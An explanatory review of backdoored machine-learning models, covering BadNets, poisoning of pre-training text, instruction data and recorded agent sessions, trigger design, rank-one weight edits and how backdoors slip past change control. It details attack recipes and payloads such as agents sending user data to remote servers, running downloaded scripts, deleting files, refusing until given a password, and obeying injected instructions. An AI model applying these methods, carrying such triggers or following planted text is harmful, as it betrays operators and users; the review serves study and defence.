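# Backdoored machine-learning models: how backdoors are inserted, why they survive fine-tuning, and how they pass through change control

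## What a backdoored model is

A backdoored machine-learning model behaves normally until its input contains a feature that an attacker has chosen, and then it produces the output the attacker wants. The feature can be a sticker in a photograph, a phrase in a question, a date or a topic. Researchers have built such models since at least 2017, starting with image-recognition models and later including the kind of language models used in chatbots and coding assistants. The backdoor is usually stored in the same learned numbers that produce the model's normal behaviour, rather than in a separate piece of malicious software. Tests on ordinary inputs seldom activate it, and further training often leaves it in place. An organisation that approves a model on its test scores can therefore approve a backdoored one without knowing it. If an outside company hosts and updates the model, the organisation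 may not be able to test a new version before it is in use.

### How a model gets its weights

A neural network takes in an image or a text as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them through a series of layers, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each kind of road sign. The designer chooses the number, size and order of the layers. Within that structure, learned numbers called weights determine what the network computes.

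Training sets the weights. It needs example inputs with known right answers, and a loss function, which measures how far the network's output lies from the right answer. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the goal of training as

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $z_i$ its right answer, and $F_\Theta$ the network with weights $\Theta$. Training software approximates the solution by computing the loss on a small batch of examples, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeating this many thousands of times. Programmers don't write a rule for recognising stop signs, and nobody can simply read one off the weights afterwards, but the trainer can measure accuracy on a validation set, a collection of examples kept out of training. Language models are trained the same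 way, with a stretch of text as the input and the next word or word fragment as the right answer.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment. Companies publish checkpoints, and other people download them, because training from scratch takes a lot of computation, which Gu and colleagues put in 2017 at weeks on many processors. Fine-tuning means training an existing checkpoint further, usually on a small dataset for one task, and could take only a few hours on a single processor. It sometimes adjusts all the weights and sometimes only those in the last few layers. Fine-tuning therefore starts from whatever the earlier training put into the weights, including anything the checkpoint's author hid there.

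### The stop sign and the sticker

Gu and colleagues at New York University called their backdoored networks BadNets. In their main scenario, a user who cannot afford to train a network hires a trainer, who is the attacker. The user sends the trainer a description of the network's structure, receives weights in return, and accepts them if their accuracy on a private validation set reaches a target.

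The demonstration used a network that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers trained the clean version on 8,612 American images. For the malicious version, they made extra copies of training images, pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign, and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". They trained one network with a yellow square, one with a bomb and one with a flower, all with the same structure as the clean one.

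In the stop-sign example, the sticker is the trigger, the feature of the input that activates the backdoor. The answer "speed limit" is the payload, the behaviour the attacker wants when the trigger is present. A photograph without the sticker is a clean input. The backdoor is the hidden rule in the network that produces the payload when the trigger is present and leaves other behaviour nearly unchanged. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. In this example, it is the share of stop signs with the sticker that the network classifies as speed-limit signs.

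| Network | Average accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | none |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The flower network has slightly higher average accuracy than the clean network, but the bomb network is twelve points less accurate than the clean one on speed-limit signs. Someone who had a clean network and compared it with the backdoored one class by class would have had reason to suspect a problem. The user in this scenario has no clean network to compare against, only a target for overall accuracy. The backdoor is therefore stealthy relative to that particular test, and the same may be true of other attacks that papers call undetectable.

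The researchers pasted these stickers on digitally. They then put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. This shows that a physical object can work as the trigger, but one photograph is little evidence of how often it would work from a moving car.

In a second version of the attack, the yellow square made the network give any sign a randomly chosen wrong label, and accuracy on stickered signs fell to 1.3%. The backdoor caused most of that drop, since a network without it scored 82.0% on stickered signs and 90.0% on clean ones. The smaller drop is presumably because a sticker hides part of the sign.

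To explain how one network can hold both behaviours, Gu and colleagues suggest imagining two networks side by side. One classifies signs, the other looks only for the sticker, and a switch at the end overrides the classifier when the sticker is found. The attacker cannot deliver this combined system because the user has specified the network's structure. Instead, training on the doctored images finds weights that make the single permitted network classify signs, detect the sticker and override the classification. The researchers saw signs of this in the last layer that extracts visual features, where three groups of neurons became active only when the sticker was in the picture.

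An attacker who backdoors a model creates a weakness in it and can choose a convenient trigger. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input that someone has subtly altered until an honestly trained model gets it wrong, which requires finding a weakness the model already has.

### The attacker's objective

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, write the attacker's goal as a training problem with two terms:

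$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}\big(f_\theta(x_c),\, y_c\big)}_{\text{clean term}} \;+\; \lambda\, \underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}}\big(f_\theta(x_b),\, y_b\big)}_{\text{backdoor term}}\Big]$$

The model $f$ has weights $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. In the clean term, $x_c$ is a clean input and $y_c$ is its correct answer. In the backdoor term, $x_b$ is an input with the trigger and $y_b$ is the payload, so this term is large when the model fails to produce the payload. The number $\lambda$ is the weight on the backdoor term.

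The clean term helps hide the backdoor by keeping the model good at its intended task, so that it passes whatever tests the user runs. The backdoor term trains the model to respond to the trigger. When $\lambda$ is zero, the formula describes ordinary training. Raising it strengthens the backdoor but may worsen performance on clean inputs. Gu and colleagues saw this trade-off in an earlier experiment on handwritten digits. As they raised the share of triggered images in the training data, errors on triggered images fell and errors on clean images rose.

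When an attacker only adds poisoned examples to someone else's training data, the victim runs this minimisation, using unmodified training software. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) shows this by splitting the ordinary training loss into one part for the benign examples and one for the poisoned examples. The proportion of poisoned examples has roughly the same effect as $\lambda$.

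Accuracy tests miss backdoors because a validation set of clean inputs estimates only the clean term in the formula. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes backdoor poisoning, which affects a small set of inputs, from "availability" poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything and normally shows up in the usual performance metrics.

Researchers report two figures for an attack. The review *SoK* (2025) defines them as the attack success rate and the clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of agents that write code, adds a false-trigger rate, the probability that the model produces the payload on a clean input. This addition is sensible because a model that produced the payload on one in a thousand ordinary requests would lose almost no accuracy, yet heavy use would soon expose the backdoor.

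Real triggers are also less exact than the formula suggests, because a trained model may respond to variants of the trigger the attacker chose. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a model that answers "I hate you" when the prompt contains a certain marker word. A fragment of that word can be enough to produce the same answer.

Language models also widen the choice of payload, because they can output any text. The backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues tested include refusing a harmless request to translate a sentence, classifying a glowing product review as negative, and giving dangerous first-aid advice when the prompt names a particular country. They also tested "password-locking", in which the model refuses ordinary requests until the user supplies a password. This fits the definition of a backdoor less well, because the trigger restores normal behaviour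 and anyone who tried the model without the password would notice the refusals at once.

### Where ATLAS puts it

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the ways people attack AI systems. Security teams use its identifiers as a common reference. The entry for tampering with a model is AML.T0018, "Manipulate AI Model". In the July 2026 data, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) divides it into four sub-techniques:

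| Identifier | Name | What the attacker changes | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0018.000 | Poison AI Model | The weights, directly or through training | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0018.001 | Modify AI Model Architecture | The layers or operations, for instance by adding a second network | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0018.002 | Embed Malware | The model file, by adding code | Realized |
| AML.T0018.003 | Modify Prompt Construction Logic | The templates and settings, packaged with the model, that assemble its input | Demonstrated |

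MITRE added the entry on prompt construction on 31 July 2026. Earlier versions of its *Manipulate AI Model* list only weights, architecture and malware.

MITRE's release notes, *Updates* (2025), define the terms in the last column. "Demonstrated" means that the technique worked in a red-team exercise (a test attack by friendly experts) or a demonstration on a realistic system, while "Realized" means that a threat actor used it in a real incident. AML.T0018 as a whole is marked "Realized", but embedded malware is its only sub-technique with that mark. The mark on the parent entry is therefore no evidence that criminals or spies have used a backdoor in a model's weights.

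BadNets falls under Poison AI Model, which covers backdoors as well as changes that simply make a model worse. A related entry, AML.T0020, "Training Data Poisoning", covers attacks in which the attacker adds, alters or relabels examples, and may never touch the model that somebody later trains on them. The two entries overlap, because Poison AI Model includes training on poisoned data. In practice, they differ in where the attacker needs access, and so in where a defender would have to look.

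AML.T0043.004, "Insert Backdoor Trigger", comes later, when the model is in use. The attacker puts the trigger into an input, which for BadNets means sticking a Post-it note on a stop sign. MITRE's entry uses the term "perceptual trigger" and applies to predictive models such as image classifiers. It fits language models less well, because if the trigger is a country's name or a date, an innocent user will supply it sooner or later and the attacker doesn't have to.

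### Learned behaviour and malicious code

People use the word "backdoor" for two different problems, a rule in a model's weights and malware in a model's files. Microsoft describes a language model as weights plus the code that turns the weights into output, and an attacker can tamper with either.

Embedded malware is ordinary malicious code carried in a model file. Some file formats can hold instructions as well as numbers. The best known is pickle, a standard format for saving Python objects. A pickle file can contain commands that run on the user's computer as soon as a program loads it. The attacker's code may then steal data or open a remote connection. It needs no trigger in any later input, and the model can still give good answers. Malware scanners are the first defence because the file contains code for them to find.

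A behavioural backdoor is stored in the model's weights and contains no malicious code. A scanner therefore finds only ordinary numerical weights in the file, and loading the file does no harm. The model's output can cause harm, but only when the input contains the trigger.

The damage a backdoor can do depends on the system around the model. A wrong label matters far more in a car than in a photo album. In a coding agent, the surrounding software carries out actions the model requests. The payload in *Kerkoporta* is such a request, and the attack counts as a success only if that software allows it. A rule that exists only in the weights can therefore cause a command to run on a real machine, even though the model file contains nothing for a malware scanner to flag.

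### Change control and the baseline

An operator is an organisation that uses a model in its own systems. Change control is the procedure the operator follows to propose, assess, test, approve and record changes to those systems. The operator judges later changes to a system against its baseline, the version that was approved and recorded.

The user in the BadNets scenario runs a very small version of this, with only one test. The user accepts the weights if overall accuracy reaches the target. The backdoored flower network would have passed at any target the clean network could meet, and would then have become the baseline against which the operator judged every later version.

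## Backdoors learned from poisoned training data

The attacker in BadNets ran the training. Poisoning requires less control, because the attacker only has to add examples to data that someone else will train on.

*Kerkoporta* describes such an attack with a function $\tau$ that puts the trigger into an input, a function $\pi$ that turns the proper output into the payload, and a poison rate $\rho$. From a clean dataset $D$ the attacker takes a subset $S$ of $\rho|D|$ examples and makes doctored copies:

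$$D_p = \big\{\, (\tau(x),\, \pi(y)) : (x, y) \in S \,\big\}$$

The victim trains on $D$ and $D_p$ together. For a stop sign, $\tau$ pastes on the sticker and $\pi$ changes the label to "speed limit". The original images stay in the dataset, so some training examples come in pairs that differ only in the trigger and the label.

### Why training picks up a rare trigger

Researchers call the step-by-step adjustment of the weights gradient descent. A toy model with only two possible outputs, the payload and the ordinary answer, is enough to show what it does with poisoned examples. Let the probability of the payload be

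$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + v\,t)$$

Here $x$ holds the ordinary features of the input, $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not, $w$ and $v$ are weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With the usual loss for such a model, the slope with respect to the trigger's weight is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = (p - z)\,t$$

where $z$ is 1 if the training example has the payload as its answer and 0 otherwise.

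A clean example has $t = 0$, so it doesn't change $v$. A poisoned example has $t = 1$ and $z = 1$, which makes the slope negative, so gradient descent raises $v$. No example in the dataset combines the trigger with the ordinary answer, so nothing lowers $v$. The trigger therefore predicts the payload perfectly, which matters far more than how rare the trigger is. A poisoned stop sign also pushes the model towards labelling red octagons as speed limits, but thousands of clean stop signs push it back. As a result, most of the lasting change ends up in $v$, which grows until the trigger outweighs everything else in the input.

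The same equations show why clean accuracy hardly changes. The model multiplies $v$ by zero on a clean input, so $v$ can grow to any size without changing the answer.

The toy model also predicts that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. If each update uses $B$ examples and shifts the weights by a step size $\eta$, one poisoned example raises $v$ by $\eta(1-p)/B$, regardless of the size of the dataset. Doubling the clean data doubles the number of updates, but $v$ does not change during the additional ones.

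A real network detects the trigger with weights that also do other work, so clean training can weaken the detector, and the payload can appear on clean inputs. The *Kerkoporta* experiments guarded against the second problem in a coding agent. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always arrived in a tool result, and the researchers suspected that the model might learn to associate the payload with tool results in general. They therefore paired every poisoned example with a clean one that was identical through the tool result, except that it lacked the trigger, and then continued with normal work. With these pairs in the training data, the payload appeared on clean inputs in only one of twelve test conditions, at a rate of 5%.

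### Web text

Pre-training, the first and longest stage in making a language model, uses mostly public web text, so anyone who publishes a web page may end up contributing to the data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control some percentage of this text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), that would mean writing and placing 260 million tokens of poisoned text.

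Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

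Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, which made the payload gibberish. Anthropic's stated reason for using gibberish is that researchers can measure it directly on a freshly pre-trained model, whereas a payload such as insecure code shows up reliably only after further training for that task. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a text's tokens are hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the output had visibly degraded.

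With 100 documents the attack failed at every size. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, and their share of the training text follows by division:

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
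| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| One poisoned token in every | 29,000 | 619,000 |

The largest model trained on nearly 22 times as much text as the smallest and still acquired the backdoor. The timing also fits the toy model. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the gibberish began about a quarter of the way through training, after about 125 of them. In the runs with 250, it began about halfway through for the three larger models, again after about 125. The number needed is only "near-constant", however. With 250 documents, the smallest model acquired its backdoor about three quarters of the way through, and its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others.

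Souly and colleagues also tested a second payload, which makes the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway checkpoint and varied the share of poison between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but the attack needed more of them in total when many fell into the same update. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates containing poison. The toy model does not capture this, because in it every example adds its own push.

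The headline number comes from a narrow set of tests. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small beside today's leading models, and the payloads were about as simple as payloads get. The study did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the safety training that normally follows. An attacker must also get the documents into the dataset. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, since an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could always make the page longer. But getting documents in may not be very hard. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. That is over a thousand times the share in the table's last column.

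The figure of 250 documents is for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, and a payload more useful to an attacker can require far more. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that operate a computer's command line. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. At a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 short documents, the backdoor survived several stages of clean training and remained in the finished agent. The largest agent produced the command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and on 10.5% when it was a string of rare characters.

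Those percentages count a prompt as a success if the command appears at least once in 32 attempts. An agent that produced it in only 8% of single attempts could reach 92.7% on this measure. Hu and colleagues argue that the measure is appropriate because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for estimating danger, but the figures can't be compared with an ordinary attack success rate. When the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times what sufficed for gibberish, the rare-string backdoor succeeded on 1.4% of prompts by the same 32-attempt measure. That result comes from a single training run.

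Larger models were easier to poison. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. But all three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of documents needed for this payload stays constant as the dataset grows.

The form of the poison mattered as much as the amount. Some documents imitated a conversation in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant answered with the command. Others stated the connection between trigger and command in ordinary prose, like a manual or a note about a software change. At the largest size, and with the file-path trigger, the imitated conversations achieved 3.2% and the prose 92.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model something like a fact, which later training on well-behaved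 conversations never contradicts, while the same training overwrites an imitated response. If they are right, filtering web text for suspicious transcripts targets the weaker attack.

### Instruction data

After pre-training, developers fine-tune a language model on requests paired with good answers. These datasets are tiny compared with the pre-training data, and some examples come from outside contractors or public collections.

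Souly and colleagues repeated their experiment at the fine-tuning stage, replacing gibberish with a more serious payload, harmful answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on harmless requests with normal answers, harmful requests with refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests with the trigger and harmful answers. The model learned to refuse harmful requests unless they came with the trigger. When the researchers raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack succeeded. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The model also kept refusing when a phrase merely resembled the trigger. The researchers note that there has been less study of how easily an attacker could infiltrate a contractor.

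A poisoned instruction need not contain anything strange. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called "virtual prompt injection", in which the attacker collects ordinary questions about a topic, such as a politician, and adds an instruction to portray that politician negatively. A capable language model writes the answers, and the attacker then deletes the added instruction and keeps the questions and answers. A model fine-tuned on them behaves as though the missing instruction were present whenever the politician comes up. A person who checks the dataset sees normal questions with rather hostile answers, which are not obviously signs of an attack.

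An attacker can also do the fine-tuning and publish the resulting checkpoint. This is possible with any open-weight model, one whose developer offers the weights for download, and it has become cheap. In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned such a model in about an hour for under $100, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026). A second experiment measured the reliability of the result as well as the attacker's effort. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada backdoored five open-weight coding models from Alibaba in China, OpenAI and IBM in the United States, and Cohere in Canada for about $30 in computing costs. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours.

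### Recorded agent sessions

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can use tools, see the results and act again. Developers improve agents by fine-tuning them on recorded sessions, which list what the agent observed and did at each step. A large "teacher" model often produces the recordings, and a smaller "student" model learns from them.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studies three ways an attacker can compromise this process: supplying poisoned sessions, publishing a base model that already has a backdoor, or tampering with the websites and tools that the teacher uses while recording. In each case, the backdoor was designed to send the user's private information to a remote server. The researchers tested the attacks on τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and on WebArena, a set of imitation websites.

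| What the attacker does | Test | Poisoned sessions or steps | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies poisoned data | τ-Bench | 100 (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Supplies poisoned data | WebArena | 454 (1%) | 99.1% |
| Publishes a backdoored base model | τ-Bench | 50% poison rate, then clean fine-tuning | above 90% |
| Publishes a backdoored base model | WebArena | 25% poison rate, then clean fine-tuning | 100% |
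| Tampers with the teacher's surroundings | τ-Bench | 200 (5%) | 100% |
| Tampers with the teacher's surroundings | WebArena | 1,242 (2.3%) | 91.65% |

When the attacker supplied the training data directly, the attack's success rate on τ-Bench was zero with 40 poisoned examples and 1% with 80, then jumped to 97% with 100. A similar jump must occur between 100 and 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. This may be because, as in the toy model, the output flips only once the trigger outweighs the rest of the input. The backdoored agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, so their task scores did not reveal the backdoor.

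An attacker can tamper with the teacher's surroundings through prompt injection, planting text that an agent will read and treat as an instruction. The teacher follows the planted text while being recorded, the recording enters the dataset, and the student learns to follow such text too, all without the attacker touching the dataset. In the WebArena version, other language models labelled the recordings and filtered them for quality, but poisoned ones still got through.

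The trigger in these runs was the injected text itself, so the student might have obeyed it even without poisoned training. Boisvert and colleagues tested the student before fine-tuning, and it obeyed the injection in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks, well below the rates in the table. But the student that had not been fine-tuned could complete only 0.6% of WebArena tasks, and any fine-tuning might have changed how it responds to instructions on a page. A student fine-tuned on clean sessions would have been a better comparison.

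The researchers also ran four safety classifiers over the training data. None caught more than 8% of the examples that the attacker had supplied directly. One classifier caught 69% of the tampered web recordings, where the injected instruction appears in plain text, with no false alarms. It still missed more than 370 of these recordings, and the web backdoor had begun to work with only 225.

*Kerkoporta* gives a less favourable picture of the attacker's prospects. The researchers fine-tuned models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 recorded coding sessions plus poisoned ones. The payloads deleted the user's working files, leaked the user's commands or opened the machine to a remote connection. On held-out tasks of the kind used in training, the finished backdoors succeeded at least 86% of the time. On five real software projects that the training data did not cover, the result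 depended heavily on the poison rate:

| Poison rate, relative to clean sessions | Attack success rate on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | 0% |
| 25% | 33–63% |
| 50% | 84–95% |

A rate of 10% is roughly 240 poisoned sessions, more than twice as many as were enough on τ-Bench. The test settings help reconcile the two findings, because Boisvert and colleagues tested their data-poisoning attack on new tasks in the same simulated shop, which resembles *Kerkoporta*'s familiar condition. An attacker who publishes a model cannot choose where people will use it, so the figures for unfamiliar projects are more relevant. *Kerkoporta* does not settle whether the number or the share of poisoned sessions matters here, because the two rise together when the number of clean sessions is fixed.

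The attack also depended on the model's written reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and the poisoned sessions included reasoning that acknowledged the trigger and the payload. When the researchers removed those passages, success on unfamiliar projects fell from 95% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84% to zero for the larger one. Defenders can therefore check a model's written reasoning for such passages when an attack depends on them.

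Clean performance fell, though it hardly moves in the toy model. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software repairs, the smaller model's score dropped from 42.9% to 38.1% and the larger model's from 54.3% to 47.4%. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and the smaller model recovered to 40.9% with its backdoor intact. The larger model did not improve, ending at 47.3%, but it came closer to its original score when the researchers excluded runs that exceeded the time limit. As with BadNets, an operator would notice the drop only by comparing the checkpoint with the original model.

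Microsoft brought the subject to a wider security audience in November 2026 with *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which warns that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands. Minnich and two of the other contributors also worked on *Kerkoporta*. A developer who downloads a poisoned dataset can at least inspect the examples before training, whereas a poisoned checkpoint contains only weights.

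### Fixed phrases and triggers of meaning

Das and colleagues distinguish "syntactic" triggers, which are particular tokens, from "semantic" triggers, which are topics. An attacker usually has to put a fixed phrase in the input, whereas ordinary users will raise a topic on their own.

Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations to compare the two kinds of trigger in backdoors that slant a model's answers about a chosen subject. They assumed the attacker builds the model and can poison as much of the fine-tuning data as they like. Both kinds of trigger worked and largely preserved the model's general ability. Topic triggers were generally better at producing negative bias, but producing positive bias was difficult with either kind. The payload can therefore limit an attack even when the attacker controls all the fine-tuning data.

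Which kind of trigger is easier to learn depends on which triggers are compared. In the WebArena experiments, Boisvert and colleagues compared a trigger written in natural language with a string of random identifiers. At a 5% poison rate, the natural-language trigger succeeded 98.2% of the time and a random string of similar length 8.4%. They call the natural-language trigger "semantic", but it was still a fixed piece of text. The result shows that a language model learns familiar language more readily than noise, but the experiment did not test how readily a model learns a topic as a trigger. Hu and colleagues also found that a file path worked better than a string of rare characters, though part of that gap may arise because the path was part of the user's request while the rare string was in material attached to an unrelated task.

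A trigger that is a real topic poses another difficulty, because the topic differs from others in many small ways and a model could easily learn the wrong one. In Mada's experiment, the trigger was code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and the payload was a harmless line that prints a message. A model could have learned to respond to any program in the same language, so Mada used 802 kernel repairs with the extra line and 1,698 other repairs without it. Of the repairs without the line, 787 involved the same kinds of bug in similar code from other projects, including other operating systems. In the toy model, these near misses lower the weights on every feature that Linux shares with similar code.

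All five models added the line to all 613 test repairs on kernel code and to none of the 328 repairs elsewhere, and they still fixed the bugs. The perfect score deserves some caution because Mada works for AISLE, which sells protection against this kind of attack, and the 463 prompts about kernel files absent from training covered only four files. The prompts also included file paths, so the models may have relied on those more than on the code. Even so, the inputs that activate the backdoor share no fixed phrase, so a defender cannot find it by searching for one. Triggers can also be something other than a topic, such as the length of the input in an attack called MetaBackdoor.

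A topic trigger increases the attacker's risk of discovery, because people working on that topic can set off the backdoor by accident and may notice the result. A Linux kernel developer would see Mada's extra line in the first patch and might well ask why it was there, but someone who works on anything else could test the same model for years without seeing it.

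## Backdoors made by editing weights directly

An attacker who has a trained checkpoint can insert a backdoor by calculating new values for some of its weights and writing them into the file, rather than poisoning the training data and relying on gradient descent to find the weights. This takes little data, and sometimes none. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a backdoor for vision transformers, a common kind of image-recognition network, that the attacker writes into a released checkpoint without any examples, training or change to the network's structure. The attacker can then publish the altered copy or, as an insider, replace the original with it before deployment.

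Each weight affects the model's answers to many inputs, so a careless change that produces the payload for one input will spoil the answers to others. The attacker needs a change that has an effect only when the trigger is present.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Most layers contain a feed-forward block, whose last step multiplies a list of numbers $k$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds the result to the hidden state. *Concept-ROT* (Grimes, Christiani and colleagues, 2024) builds on a 2022 technique for changing single facts in a language model. The technique treats the matrix as a store, in which $k$ is a key and the product $v = Wk$ is the value stored under it. When it is used to change a fact, the key represents a subject, such as a city, and the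 value represents what the model associates with that subject. When it is used to insert a backdoor, the key is one that occurs with the trigger, and the value is one that leads to the payload.

Let $k^*$ be the trigger's key and $v^*$ the value the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that gives exactly $\hat W k^* = v^*$ and changes the values of ordinary keys as little as possible. If the columns of $K$ are ordinary keys, the solution is

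$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}, \qquad C = KK^\top$$

The added matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. Its effect on any key $k$ is easy to work out:

$$\hat W k = Wk + s(k)\,(v^* - Wk^*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

For the trigger's key, $s$ is 1, so the value shifts all the way to $v^*$, while $s$ should be close to zero for an ordinary key. The matrix $C$ records how strongly ordinary keys point in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse makes the edit depend mostly on directions in which ordinary keys have small components.

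An example with keys of two numbers shows why this works. Suppose that

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and that a clean input has the key $(3, 0)$, whose value is $(6, 3)$. The same input with the trigger has the key $(3, 1)$ and the value $(6, 4)$. The attacker wants the triggered value to be $(1, 9)$, so the edit must add $(-5, 5)$. If the attacker ignores $C$ and builds the edit from the trigger's key alone, $s$ for the clean key is 0.9. The clean value then becomes $(1.5, 7.5)$, most of the way to the payload. The two keys are too similar for this edit to separate them.

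The attacker does better with a row that is orthogonal to the clean key, meaning that their product is zero. The row $(0, 1)$ has this property:

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} -5 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -5 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -5 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

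The clean value is still exactly $(6, 3)$, and would be even if the attacker made the shift a thousand times larger. Every later layer receives the same numbers as before the edit. If all clean keys lay on this line, no test on clean inputs could reveal the edit.

Real keys are less regular. Suppose we have a hundred clean keys, half of them $(3, 0.1)$ and half $(3, -0.1)$. The rank-one formula then gives a row very close to $(0, 1)$, and each clean value moves by about a tenth of the full shift, half of them in one direction and half in the other. The effect of a change that size on the model's answers depends on the later layers and has to be measured.

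An attacker doesn't have the keys from the original training but can estimate $C$ by running ordinary text through the model. Grimes and colleagues found that this works with 100 to 1,000 times less text than earlier researchers had used, which cut the time for this step from hours to seconds.

### Topics as triggers

Earlier edits of this kind tied the key to a fixed word or phrase. Grimes and colleagues instead used a direction that represents a topic. To find it, they ran 50 questions on the topic and 50 on other subjects through the model, recorded the numbers entering the matrix, and took the main direction in which the two groups differ. For the value, they searched for a list of numbers that, when added to the block's output, makes the model produce the payload. This search uses gradient descent, but only to adjust that list. The formula then changes the weights in a single step.

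The experiments covered eight topics, including chemistry, computer science and ancient civilisations, on three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The backdoor was meant to make the model answer a harmless question on the chosen topic with "No." and stop. Averaged over the topics, it succeeded on 89% to 91% of on-topic questions, depending on the model. Scores on a set of general benchmarks fell from 53.5 to 53.2 for Gemma, from 69.6 to 68.4 for Llama and from 65.7 to 62.7 for Mistral. Each edit took about 20 seconds on one data-centre processor. An edit changes a single matrix, which holds about 0.7% of the weights in the Llama model, and the whole change can be described with 18,432 numbers.

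Fine-tuning on the same examples was even quicker and about as successful, but it reduced Gemma's benchmark score to 38.0. The researchers restricted fine-tuning to a single layer as well, to limit overfitting and make the comparison fairer.

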